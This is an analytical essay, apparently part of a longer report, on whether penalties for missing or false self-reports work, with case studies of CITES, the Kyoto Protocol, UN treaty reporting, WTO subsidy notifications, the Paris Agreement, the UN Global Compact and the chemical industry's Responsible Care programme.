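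Even a filed report may leave a lot out. Shadbolt's team compared the illegal trade reports with a second database that draws on customs organisations, conservation groups and other sources. For the countries and years with a report, the second database held about 7,500 seizure records, and around 5,000 seizures in it were missing from the reports. The illegal trade report carries no penalty. The trade report does, but its penalty wouldn't prevent similar omissions because it depends only on whether the figures arrive.

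A country can file its reports and still not meet the treaty's other requirements. In early 2005 the United States reopened wildlife trade with Liberia after the country had dealt with its overdue reports. Within weeks the CITES secretariat pointed out that Liberia was still under a separate suspension for not showing progress on a wildlife law, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service closed the border to its wildlife again. In May 2024, 69 CITES members still had laws that fell short of the treaty's basic requirements, and many of them file trade reports without trouble.

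### Who ends up under suspension

After each round of suspensions, one or two countries take years to file, if they file at all. In February 2025 the suspended countries were Afghanistan (since 2013), Grenada (2016), Djibouti (2018), Sao Tome and Principe (2022) and Somalia (2024).

Critics see such cases as proof that suspension punishes countries that lack the means to comply. A 2016 CITES paper offers some support for this view. It covered 24 countries that had been under trade suspensions for more than two years, mostly over unsustainable exports rather than missing reports. Those countries often said they wanted the suspensions lifted but lacked the money or technical skill to do what the committee asked. Only four had adequate wildlife laws, and five had filed no annual report since 2010.

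Brunei is one of the richest countries in the world per head, yet it defaulted twice. Each time it produced several years of reports within weeks of a threat, so it evidently could have compiled them earlier. The Bahamas, another wealthy country, was on the 2025 list. Suspensions fall only on developing states, but United Nations practice counts both of these countries as developing, so the category includes governments that haven't bothered to report as well as governments that can't. The speed of the response is a rough way to tell them apart. A country that files within 60 days was able to file, while a silence as long as Afghanistan's could have either cause.

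A more serious criticism is that the system treats countries unevenly. Scanlon, who supports it, complained in a piece he wrote alone after the November 2023 meeting that the committee increasingly skips the gradual steps in its own guidelines and moves straight towards sanctions. He described disputes about whether the secretariat's findings were accurate and why it had brought some countries before the committee and not others. He warned that if governments come to see the process as arbitrary, they may stop inviting the secretariat to inspect, or challenge a suspension at the World Trade Organization. No country had brought such a challenge in the treaty's first fifty years, though some had threatened to.

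These complaints apply least to missing reports. The committee can count whether a country has sent three documents, so it has much less room for judgement than when it decides whether a breeding farm is genuine. Only the term "adequate justification" is vague, and it could allow the committee to treat a well-connected government more leniently than an isolated one.

The legal basis is also firmer here. At the 2023 meeting, Canada and China argued that the committee may judge members only against the treaty, while many others wanted it to enforce resolutions as well. Scanlon agrees with Canada and China on the law. On their view, the committee can act when a member fails to file a trade or implementation report, because the treaty requires both. It could not punish a member for failing to file a report on illegal trade, which only a resolution requires.

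Scanlon, who used to run the secretariat, argues that the compliance process as a whole has advanced the treaty much faster than would otherwise have happened, but he offers no comparison. The two rounds in which 14 of 16 defaults ended in reports give his claim some support on filing. Showing that the process also improved wildlife laws or the state of wild populations would take different evidence.

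CITES has meanwhile expanded its help for countries that struggle to comply. Its December 2025 conference continued the Compliance Assistance Programme, subject to outside funding. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025), the conference also encouraged developing countries under compliance review to request money to send up to two delegates to the meetings that discuss them. Members voted 66 to 3 against an American proposal to consider ending the fund for such delegates. Paying for travel answers part of the complaint about fairness, since a government that can't afford to attend can't explain why its reports are late.

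### Losing the right to trade carbon

CITES penalises a missing report but not a bad one. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty agreed in 1997, penalised countries for unreliable accounts. It capped the greenhouse gas emissions of most industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012 and let a country that stayed under its cap sell the spare tonnes to a country that was over. Buyers had to be able to trust that the spare tonnes existed, so only countries with reliable accounts could trade. Each needed a correctly calculated cap, an electronic registry to hold its units, a yearly inventory of emissions, and a "national system", meaning the offices, staff and procedures that produce the inventory.

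Teams of outside experts reviewed these accounts. If a team found a serious problem that the country did not fix during the review, the case could go to the Enforcement Branch, a panel of ten people who served as individuals, not as government delegates. The panel's deadlines were measured in weeks. If it found against a country, it could bar the country from carbon trading and give it three months to present a plan for fixing the problem. The country could resume trading once the panel was satisfied that the problem was fixed.

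The UNFCCC, the secretariat of the United Nations climate treaties, lists twelve cases before the panel, involving eleven countries. Between 2008 and 2011, the panel barred six of these countries from trading. Most of the six had been trading and lost the right to do so, but the panel declared Greece and Croatia ineligible before they had qualified.

| Country | Fault | Barred | Readmitted | Repair |
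| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | Inventory system unreliable after the work passed to a new team | April 2008 | November 2008 (7 months) | New team and clear division of duties in place |
| Croatia | Added 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 baseline | November 2009 | February 2012 (26 months) | Cap recalculated without the addition |
| Bulgaria | Too little staff and capacity to produce a sound inventory | June 2010 | February 2011 (7 months) | More staff, firmer rules and a better inventory |
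| Romania | Weak inventory system, especially for forests and other land | August 2011 | July 2012 (11 months) | Better land data and stronger arrangements |
| Ukraine | Incomplete and poorly documented estimates | October 2011 | March 2012 (5 months) | Revised estimates and a stronger inventory system |
| Lithuania | Weak inventory system, especially for forests and other land | December 2011 | October 2012 (10 months) | New land data and stronger arrangements |

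All six countries fixed the fault, five of them in less than a year. CITES suspensions have been less successful with long-term defaulters, and they hardly address accuracy, which was the problem here. The difference is due to expert review. The protocol had paid for experts to go through the accounts, which gave it a high p in the terms of the Harrow example. The panel therefore knew what was wrong and could keep a country out until another check showed an improvement.

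Croatia took longest because it was defending the principle that its baseline should reflect the electricity it had drawn from power stations in other Yugoslav republics in 1990, when it was part of Yugoslavia. An earlier decision under the parent climate convention had allowed it to add 3.5 million tonnes to its baseline, but the panel held that the decision did not apply under the protocol. Croatia's cap was 95% of its baseline for each of five years, so the addition was worth 3.5 × 0.95 × 5, or about 16.6 million tonnes of permitted emissions. Croatia appealed to the full conference of members, withdrew the appeal in 2011 and then recalculated its permitted emissions. It was about to join the European Union, which may have mattered as much as the trading ban.

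It is hard to say how much of the other five repairs the ban explains. Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had a clear financial motive, because the collapse of their heavy industry after 1989 had left them far below their caps, with many spare units to sell. Greece had no comparable stock, yet it repaired its system in seven months. Embarrassment may have been enough, or pressure from the European Union, whose law required sound inventories from every member state. Four of the barred countries already belonged to the Union, so the effect of the protocol's ban on them can't be separated from the effect of EU law.

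The bans also did not reduce emissions. The countries with units to sell had already met their caps through economic collapse when the panel reviewed their accounts. Better land data made Lithuania's figures more credible but did not change its emissions.

### Canada leaves

Canada responded very differently to a demand that cost little to meet and one that cost a lot. In 2008 experts reported that Canada had not set up its registry on time, and the case went to the Enforcement Branch. By the time the branch met to decide, the registry was working, and the branch closed the case without a penalty. Canada had complied under threat, much as the eight CITES members did in the 60 days after November 2023.

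Canada had promised to cap its emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above that level. With so little time left, it could comply only by buying a huge number of units abroad, which the environment minister, Peter Kent, said would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011 Canada gave formal notice that it was leaving the protocol. The notice period was a year, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period covered by the cap ended. The panel never ruled on whether Canada had met the cap.

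Canada would also have faced little penalty if it had stayed in and missed its cap. The protocol deducted a country's excess emissions, plus 30%, from its cap for the next period and banned it from selling units. The ban would not have mattered because Canada needed to buy units and had none to sell. Canada had already said it would not accept a cap for the next period, so there would have been nothing to deduct the excess from. By leaving, it avoided a public finding of failure and any argument about what it still owed.

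The six barred countries could regain access to the market by hiring staff and improving their data. Canada had no similarly inexpensive remedy. It had to weigh billions of dollars against its reputation among the protocol's remaining members. It left the protocol but stayed in the parent climate convention and later joined the Paris Agreement. Leaving CITES gives a country less relief, because members still require equivalent documents for its wildlife. The United Arab Emirates, the only state ever to leave, withdrew in 1988 and rejoined two years later.

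## How much do treaties get when a missing report costs nothing?

CITES members file about twice as many of the reports that carry a trade penalty if missed as they do illegal trade reports, which carry no penalty. Part of that gap comes from differences in how hard the reports are to compile. Governments are also supposed to report on themselves under the United Nations human rights treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the subsidy rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Paris climate agreement, but the committees for these agreements take nothing of material value from governments that don't report.

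| Regime | What members report | Share filed | What happens to a silent member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN human rights treaties | Laws and practice under each treaty | 16% of reports on time (2010 and 2011) | Its name goes on an overdue list, and it may face a review without a report |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories, outbreaks, vaccine plants | Roughly half of members a year (early 2020s) | Its name is missing from a list of filers |
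| WTO subsidy rules | Subsidies, every two years | 44% of members, 16 months after the deadline (October 2026) | Reminders and offers of help |
| Paris Agreement | Emissions and progress on climate plans | 88% of members with a binding duty, 18 months after the deadline (July 2026) | Letters, offers of help and, at most, a finding of fact |

The shares can't be ranked because they count different things. The human rights figure is the oldest, published in 2012 by Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. It is also the strictest, because it counts only reports submitted on time. Including reports up to a year late raised the share to about a third.

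### Human rights and germ weapons

Governments must submit many human rights reports. The nine main treaties each have their own committee of experts. The racial discrimination convention alone requires a state to report within a year of joining and then every two years, according to the United Nations' *Status of submission of reports by States Parties*.

The committees publish the names of states whose reports are late, and they can review a country without its report, using information from campaign groups and other UN bodies. The review is the stronger measure, because a government that will be reviewed anyway gains little by not reporting and loses the chance to put its own case first. Neither measure has solved the problem. In 2013 the committees' chairs expressed "deep concern" about late and missing reports and made the subject a standing item at their annual meeting (United Nations,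 2018).

Better filing would also achieve little if the committees had no time to read the reports. Several already had backlogs in 2012, even though most states were late, and money has since become scarcer. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports the treaty system, reports that committees with powers to visit countries have had to cancel visits or postpone them indefinitely.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, which a United Nations paper describes as a way to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Roughly half of the more than 180 members now file in a typical year. That share has risen for about a decade, according to CBW Events, which publishes accounts of the treaty's meetings. Filing can therefore improve without a penalty. An online filing system funded by Germany and the European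 Union may have helped, but it opened only in 2019, after the rise had begun.

The only consequence for a state that doesn't report is being left off *CBM statistics*, a public list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). A state that does report can still keep its declaration from the public, because the office publishes it only with the state's consent. Other governments can read it, but a journalist or scientist who knows the laboratory in question can't contradict it. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, list restricted access among the system's weaknesses, along with low participation and doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate. Since 2012, governments have discussed how to raise participation, but according to a speaker in a United Nations transcript, they last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly.

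### Subsidies at the World Trade Organization

WTO members must declare their subsidies every two years so that trading partners can see which industries a government is helping. The WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026) reports that, as of 30 October 2026, 73 members had submitted the declaration due in June 2025 and 93 had not. For 1995, 77% of members submitted one. That figure may be inflated because members have had three decades to file late, but lateness can't explain the whole decline. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) reports that about half the members had still not submitted their 2021 or 2023 declarations at the end of 2025. It also cites a British report that many of the declarations submitted are incomplete and of very poor quality.

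Subsidies seem to be a special case. *WTO Goods Council Debates Tariff Rules, Trade Concerns and Multilateral Trade Reforms*, from the newsletter World Trade Scanner, puts compliance across all WTO notifications at 78.7% at the end of 2025, slightly up from the year before. A likely reason compliance is lower for subsidies is that listing them gives a government's rivals material for a complaint.

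Members disagree about how many missing reports are withheld deliberately. Hoda (2023), in *WTO Reform*, finds the record of the top 50 or so trading nations reasonably satisfactory and says most of the shortfall comes from the poorest countries, small islands and others with few officials. Hoda would simplify the forms and ask these countries to report less often. The United States replies that many of the missing documents are "nil notifications", in which a member need only state that it has nothing to declare. The WTO secretariat invited 33 members to a three-day workshop in November 2026 on preparing their subsidy declarations, but by the end of October only nine had said they would come. The other 24 may not care, or they may have too few staff to send anyone.

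In November 2018 the United States, the European Union, Japan, Argentina, Costa Rica and Taiwan proposed taking privileges away from WTO members that did not notify. The approach came from the WTO's treatment of members that fall behind with their dues. A member more than a year late would have lost the right to chair WTO bodies and paid a surcharge on its budget contribution, and other governments would have ignored its questions when the WTO reviewed their trade policies. After two years it would have become an "inactive member". It would have been called that whenever it spoke in the General Council, the WTO's main standing body, and allowed to speak in formal meetings only after everyone else.

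Developing countries objected that most late members lacked staff and money, so punishment would burden them further without producing a report. In *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO*, a paper from a think tank of developing countries, Kwa and Lunenborg (2019) argued that the existing duties were already burdensome. Critics also asked why the plan covered trade in goods but not services or intellectual property. India, Cuba and the African Group put forward a rival proposal, according to CSIS's *Transparency at the WTO*.

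The sponsors dropped the surcharge in one of the first revisions and the remaining punitive measures in the ninth, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *WTO members praise revamped U.S. transparency proposal*. Members still didn't agree, and at a later meeting India, and Cameroon on behalf of the African Group, worried that the text could be used to introduce new obligations, Inside U.S. Trade reported. The WTO decides by consensus, so the members who stood to lose privileges could block the plan, even after the penalties were gone. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative complained that the membership had rejected the principle behind the sanctions, even though they were meant only for chronic offenders that didn't need technical help (USTR 2025). The General Council met for two days in October 2026 and reached no decisions on reform (McLoone 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes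 Without Decisions*).

The original plan probably would not have brought in many reports. Losing the chance to chair a committee might have bothered a middle-sized trading power, but a small state that rarely sends anyone to meetings would have felt only the surcharge, which the sponsors dropped first.

The European Union has since suggested the reverse, that "notified measures should enjoy better treatment than non-notified measures". If declared subsidies were harder to challenge than hidden ones, a government would lose less by declaring a subsidy than by being caught hiding it, which is the condition Kaplow and Shavell set for honest self-reporting. However, some harmful subsidies would gain protection because a government had declared them.

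### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement has the best filing record of the four, although its rules forbid penalties. Governments had until 31 December 2024 to send their first biennial transparency report, which covers emissions and progress on their promised climate plans. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose.

A committee of twelve experts follows up missing reports, but UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* states that it may not "impose penalties or sanctions". When a mandatory report is missing, the committee must open a case. It can then talk to the government, help it approach sources of funding and training, or recommend an action plan. Its strongest measure is a finding of fact, a formal statement that the country has not met its duty. In such a case, the committee may not examine the content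 of what the country has sent. It can take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report only if the country agrees, and in July 2026 it was still working out what that phrase means.

About 60% of the countries required to report met the deadline. PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) counted 37 without complete reports in April 2025 and 33 that July. A year later, 14 of the 119 countries still lacked complete reports, according to PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). Of the 75 countries for which reporting was optional, 28 had reported.

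That 88% is higher than the 77% CITES gets for its trade report, which carries a penalty for not filing, but the comparison overstates how well Paris does because its figure leaves out the countries least able to report and includes reports up to 18 months late. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) gives a figure of 137 countries reporting by the end of October 2026, about 71% of all members, with reports covering some 85% of global emissions. Failing to report can also have a consequence under Paris, because a country must have filed its latest emissions inventory to trade emission cuts under the agreement's carbon market rules.

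The committee's letters may have brought in some of the late reports, but many would probably have arrived anyway. Governments told the committee that they lacked staff, money or emissions data, or that an election or armed conflict had interrupted the work. Some of those obstacles pass with time. No comparable group of late countries went without letters, so it is hard to tell how much difference the letters made.

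A dispute over naming countries offers slightly better evidence. In 2025 the committee opened 208 cases, 171 over missing climate plans and 37 over missing reports. C2ES, an American climate think tank, estimated that about 59 were still open in August 2026. In July twelve countries had not answered any of the committee's messages. Its members disagreed about whether to name them, as they had in March, so they invited the twelve to a September meeting and warned that the decision would depend on their response. In October the committee named three countries: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea. They were the only ones still in default and silent by then, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relayed a report by the specialist outlet Climate Home News.

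Nine of the twelve had filed or at least replied within about three months. The prospect of public embarrassment may have prompted them, but the invitation may have too. Answering a letter also takes far less work than compiling a national inventory. The Congo and Senegal are among the least developed countries, so they had defaulted on climate plans, not transparency reports.

Second reports are due on 31 December 2026. A draft text from the November climate summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), "invites" governments to send them on time. Reviews of the first reports are far from complete. By July 2026, experts had carried out 84 reviews, and 49 countries had gone through the public stage, in which other governments question them about their reports. UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) projected that 108 would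 still be waiting after the November session.

The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* nevertheless calls the first round a solid start and the expert reviews constructive. Its main criticism is that governments and campaign groups have paid far less attention to the public stage than the agreement's designers hoped. Because there is no penalty for a bad report, that attention is the main thing that could make a government regret one.

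### Can a report change conduct without a penalty?

This question can't be answered from filing rates, and most of the relevant research concerns human rights. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons collected states' reports to the UN Committee against Torture and compared them with measures of how widespread torture was. In their 2019 study, they found that taking part in reporting and review was associated with less torture.

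Their 2020 article, *The Proof Is in the Process*, examines what could produce associations of this kind. It documents four mechanisms across several treaties, countries and years. Officials who repeatedly defend their country's record may come to accept the committee's standards. Preparing a report can teach a government what happens in its own prisons and lead it to set up an office that collects the data. Campaigners, journalists and legislators can use the review to put pressure on ministers. The committee's comments also develop the law by spelling out what a broadly worded treaty requires in a particular case.

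Suppose a committee finds that a country's police may hold suspects for ten days without a lawyer. Local campaigners, who have already sent the committee a "shadow report" contradicting the official one, give the finding to the newspapers. An opposition member of parliament asks the minister about it and proposes a limit of two days. At the next review, several years later, the committee asks what became of the proposal. This can happen even if the government's report is late or dishonest, because the campaigners supply what it leaves out, but only where people are free to campaign and parliament can embarrass a minister.

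The obvious objection is selection bias. Comparing only members of the torture convention removes the difference between members and outsiders, but members still choose whether to report. A government that already plans to reform its police has less to hide and probably has a ministry able to write the report. As in the dispute over the Monetary Fund's currency rule, statistical controls can't account for such intentions. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because closer scrutiny uncovers hidden abuses and makes a reporting country look worse.

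Creamer and Simmons partly meet the objection by tracing the steps between reporting and reform. Their evidence of shadow reports, press attention and legislative activity makes it less likely that the two merely coincided. It can't establish how much of the improvement came from reporting, since countries with an active press and parliament might have improved without it. A cleaner test would use delays that governments didn't cause. For example, when a committee postpones a country's review for lack of money, researchers could compare that country's conduct with that of a similar country reviewed on schedule. The present shortage of funds may be creating such cases.

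On this evidence, reporting probably helps in some countries even without penalties, though how much is uncertain. A low filing rate is therefore a poor measure of a regime's worth. A regime whose reports all arrive but go unread may do less good than one where only half the members report but domestic groups use the reports.

A penalty for not reporting can do net harm if it drives members out of the treaty. Suppose a treaty has 100 members, of which 50 report willingly, and each willing report has a benefit of 1. A new penalty gets 30 of the members that don't report to file, but their grudging reports are worth only half as much, so the gain is 15. If the penalty also makes 10 of the others leave, it does net harm whenever keeping a member is worth more than 1.5. For the Biological Weapons Convention, that value is surely much higher, because a state that leaves gives up its treaty promise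 not to make germ weapons, and no declaration about laboratories makes up for that.

The risk that members will leave varies by treaty, and leniency doesn't remove it. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 even though the committee had no power to punish it. A penalty is safest where leaving would hurt a member much more than filing would. Of the four, the WTO fits this best, because a government that left would lose its trading rights under WTO rules. But the members with missing declarations would first have to consent to the penalty.

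## Do companies behave better when a pledge scheme can expel them?

The World Trade Organization couldn't punish members that failed to report without their consent. The organisers of a corporate pledge have more freedom, because they write the membership rules and a company accepts them by joining. The largest such scheme is the United Nations Global Compact, which began in July 2000 with nearly 50 companies. Members promise to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to report every year on what they have done.

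For the UN Global Compact's report, the chief executive signs a standard statement of support, and the company either answers an online questionnaire or uploads a sustainability report. The Compact's *Communication on Progress* (2026) set this year's deadline at 31 July. Since 1 August the Compact's website has labelled companies that missed it "non-communicating". Any that still haven't filed by 31 December will lose their listing the next day. The *Integrity Measures Policy* bars both labelled and delisted companies from using the Compact's name or logo. A delisted company can return by reapplying with a completed report.

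The UN Global Compact penalizes companies almost automatically for failing to report, but hardly at all for reporting falsely. Its *Policy on Communication on Progress* (2024) states that the Compact has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor what members do. The Compact's software rejects a questionnaire with a mandatory answer missing and requires the percentages that describe a company's board to add up to 100, but a company has to enter a number for a quantitative question only if it has ticked "known". Under the same policy, a company that joins in the second half of a year can also keep its first report private, so no outsider can contradict it.

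The Compact can remove a member for its conduct, but only after someone alleges "systematic or egregious abuse". It first offers dialogue and guidance, during which it asks everyone involved to make no public statements. It expels a company only as a last resort, when the company has admitted the abuse or a court or similar body has found it guilty. It also reserves the right to drop a company whose presence damages the Compact's reputation. In the terms of the Harrow Dyes example, the chance of losing recognition is close to one for silence (q) and close to zero for a lie (p).

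### Twenty thousand departures

In October 2006 the Compact removed 335 companies that had missed two deadlines from its list of participants and marked them "inactive", a status they could reverse by filing. It began delisting companies permanently in January 2008, starting with 394. By that June the total was 630, when the Compact had 4,619 business members, according to the UN Global Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008). The total passed 1,000 in October 2009, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*.

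The Compact expelled 657 companies in 2014. It expelled 372 of them in the second half of the year, about 10% of those with a report due, but 729 new companies joined in the same six months, according to Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. *The delisting dilemma* (Larsen, 2015) found that more than 13,000 companies had joined by the end of 2014 and only 8,300 were still active, a loss of over a third.

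The UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* now lists 20,671 former participants, with removals as recent as May 2026. That total covers every reason for removal and includes universities, charities and other non-business members, so it can't be compared directly with the older company figures. Still, there are almost as many former participants as current ones, which *Compact Journal* put at over 20,000 companies and 3,000 other organisations in 2025.

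The share of members that file is harder to determine. Companies submitted 11,529 reports in 2025, according to UN Global Compact Network Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Facts & Figures from the 2025 CoP*. That is about 58% of 20,000 members, but the true rate is higher because new members don't have to report until the following year and a parent company's report also covers its subsidiaries. Delisting companies that don't file also raises the rate without producing more reports. If 80 of 100 members file and the organisers delist the other 20, the rate rises from 80% to 100%.

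The requirement probably produces some reports that would not otherwise exist. Among small and medium-sized members in Switzerland and Liechtenstein, 42% publish their sustainability work only through the Compact. It is unclear whether they report because they fear delisting, since the Compact has never exempted a comparable group from the penalty.

### Who loses the listing

*Which Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020) analysed all 15,853 companies that were active in the Compact or had left it between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized firms were more likely to leave than large and publicly traded ones, and late joiners were more likely to leave than early ones. Companies were less likely to leave if their country had a local network, a national branch of the Compact that helps members. Other research finds fewer delistings in countries where public institutions work well.

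The work of reporting is enough to explain the difference between large and small firms. A multinational usually has a sustainability report already, so filing takes an hour or two. A firm with 30 employees has to write one from scratch, in return for a logo that its customers may never have heard of. The effect of local networks fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that helping companies leads more of them to report, although networks may also have formed where companies were already keener.

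So whether a member is expelled depends largely on how much trouble the paperwork is, and only loosely on how the member behaves. The UN Global Compact acknowledged when it announced its first removals, in *Global Compact Delists 335 Companies* (2006), that a company without a report may still be following the ten principles.

Most delistings are better understood as resignations. Instead of formally resigning, a company that has lost interest can ignore the reminders and wait for the Compact to remove it. Removal is no penalty if the company already considers membership worthless.

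Expulsion is also unlikely to hurt an organisation's reputation if nobody hears about it. In November 2016 Andreas Rasche, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, noticed that the UN Global Compact's non-business membership had fallen from 5,332 to 2,983 in a month. The Compact seemed to have expelled more than 2,300 organisations, over two in five of its non-business members, for failing to report. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, welcomed the removals but complained that the Compact's news pages still had not mentioned them three weeks later.

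### What investors do with the label

The best evidence that the Compact's "non-communicating" label can hurt companies comes from the stock market. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors*, published in *Business & Society*, examined roughly 120 listed companies that received the label in 2008 or 2011. It found that their shares returned an average of 1.6 percentage points less than normal over the five trading days around the event.

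The method is an event study. The researcher estimates how a share usually moves with the market, then treats any departure from that pattern, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news. If a share normally moves exactly in line with the market but drops 0.6% over the five days while the market gains 1%, its abnormal return is −1.6%. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $16 million to its shareholders, far more than it costs to write a report.

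A loss that size is surprising for a missing form, and investors may have been reacting to what they thought lay behind it. A company that misses its report may be short of cash or changing its management. The label would then be useful news, but filing on time would not have fixed the underlying problem. Share prices were also unusually volatile in both 2008 and 2011, and if the Compact labelled several companies on the same day, a shock to their industry or region could look like a penalty for the label. Averaging over 120 companies removes much of the noise only if their share prices were moving independently.

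Some large investors read the list. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Companies fail UN's Global Compact* relays a report that a coalition managing $1.8 trillion, including Aviva Investors and Nordea, had singled out 86 listed companies that had promised to report but had not. A letter from such a large shareholder may worry a chief executive more than being named on a United Nations website. So a reputational sanction is plausible for companies with investors like these, however many there are.

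None of this applies to small private companies, which have no share price to fall and no fund managers checking the list. They could lose a customer or a loan, but an event study can't detect that. The research therefore measures the penalty only for publicly traded firms, which are less likely to leave than small firms. A fall in share price also doesn't show that a company later treated its workers better or cut its pollution.

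### Responsible Care before outside audits

Measuring companies' conduct requires data that scheme members don't control. The American chemical industry is a rare case where such data exist, because since 1987 a federal law has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The factories still report on themselves, but the law applies equally to members and non-members of a scheme.

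The industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started its Responsible Care programme in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contain over 100 management practices.

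The codes specified what firms had to set up but not what results they had to achieve. One code called for continuing cuts in waste but gave no amount, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year members assessed their own progress and submitted the result, signed by their chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

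King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this worked. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. A chemical with a threshold of one pound counted 5,000 times as much as one with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. They then estimated each plant's expected emissions for the year from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. Finally, they combined the pl

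ants' scores into one for each firm and looked at how it changed from year to year.

Members were dirtier than similar firms to begin with. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to gain from repairing the industry's reputation. In the main analysis, they then improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each firm only with itself before and after it joined or left, also estimated slower improvement among members, but the result was not statistically significant. That analysis relies on the few firms that changed status, so it could easily have missed a real effect in either direction.

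King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme sped up improvement among its members, and they were less sure that it slowed them down. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully have announced large reductions by its members. But after 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members continued at about their old pace. Non-members may have sped up because the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to them. If so, the programme did some good, but this didn't help anyone who took its logo as a sign of a cleaner firm, because the extra improvement came from firms that didn't carry it.

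In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger try to correct two weaknesses in the study. The first is selection, since firms that found it unusually hard to cut pollution may have joined to learn from others, which would make the programme look worse than it was. The second is the production data King and Lenox used to fill in the size of plants in earlier years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output fell by 20% might have entered the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

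They dealt with selection by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a factory in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company because it has already done part of what the programme requires. But the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change emissions from the company's Louisiana factory. If those emissions nevertheless differ from those of similar factories elsewhere, membership is a likely cause. The argument fails if engineers apply what they learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana factory.

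The published version, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. An earlier draft found no clear average effect in most analyses and an increase of 7 to 9% in air pollution per employee in some. Because the estimate varies this much with the sample and the model, it is a poor guide to the size of the harm. Still, there is little sign in either study that the programme reduced pollution.

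King and Lenox suggest that membership might make a firm dirtier because the label hides differences between members. Before the programme, outsiders could learn something about each firm from how it responded to public anger. Once all members displayed the same logo, a lax firm looked like a careful one and came under less pressure. Club theory predicts this dilution, which can happen even if every firm joined in good faith.

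### After outside audits began

By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had accepted that self-assessment convinced no one. It made outside certification compulsory from 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes these audits. Accredited firms visit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a working system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but they don't require it to meet any emissions limit.

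In the finished article, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They detected no average effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity. The accident result is weaker evidence because serious accidents are so rare that even a useful reduction might not show up.

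Audits may still be useful. These ones examined paperwork and procedures, and a plant can have an excellent procedure for reviewing its emissions without reducing them. Government rules also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things and the programme had less to add. Research on ISO 14001, the international environmental standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certificate, is somewhat more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful comparisons in which certified plants cut pollution more than others, and another study that found no link between certification and lower emissions.

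Certification also changed only part of the threat of expulsion. Auditors made it more likely that someone would notice a broken promise, at least where a procedure was missing, but they did not make the association less reluctant to expel members. Neither study tests what would happen if the association started expelling them.

King and Lenox cite the American nuclear industry as an example of a scheme with stronger enforcement. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants itself. It twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which inspected both times and once ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored the institute could therefore lose the use of its reactor. The regulator may not be the only reason for the institute's good record, because the nuclear industry also has fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

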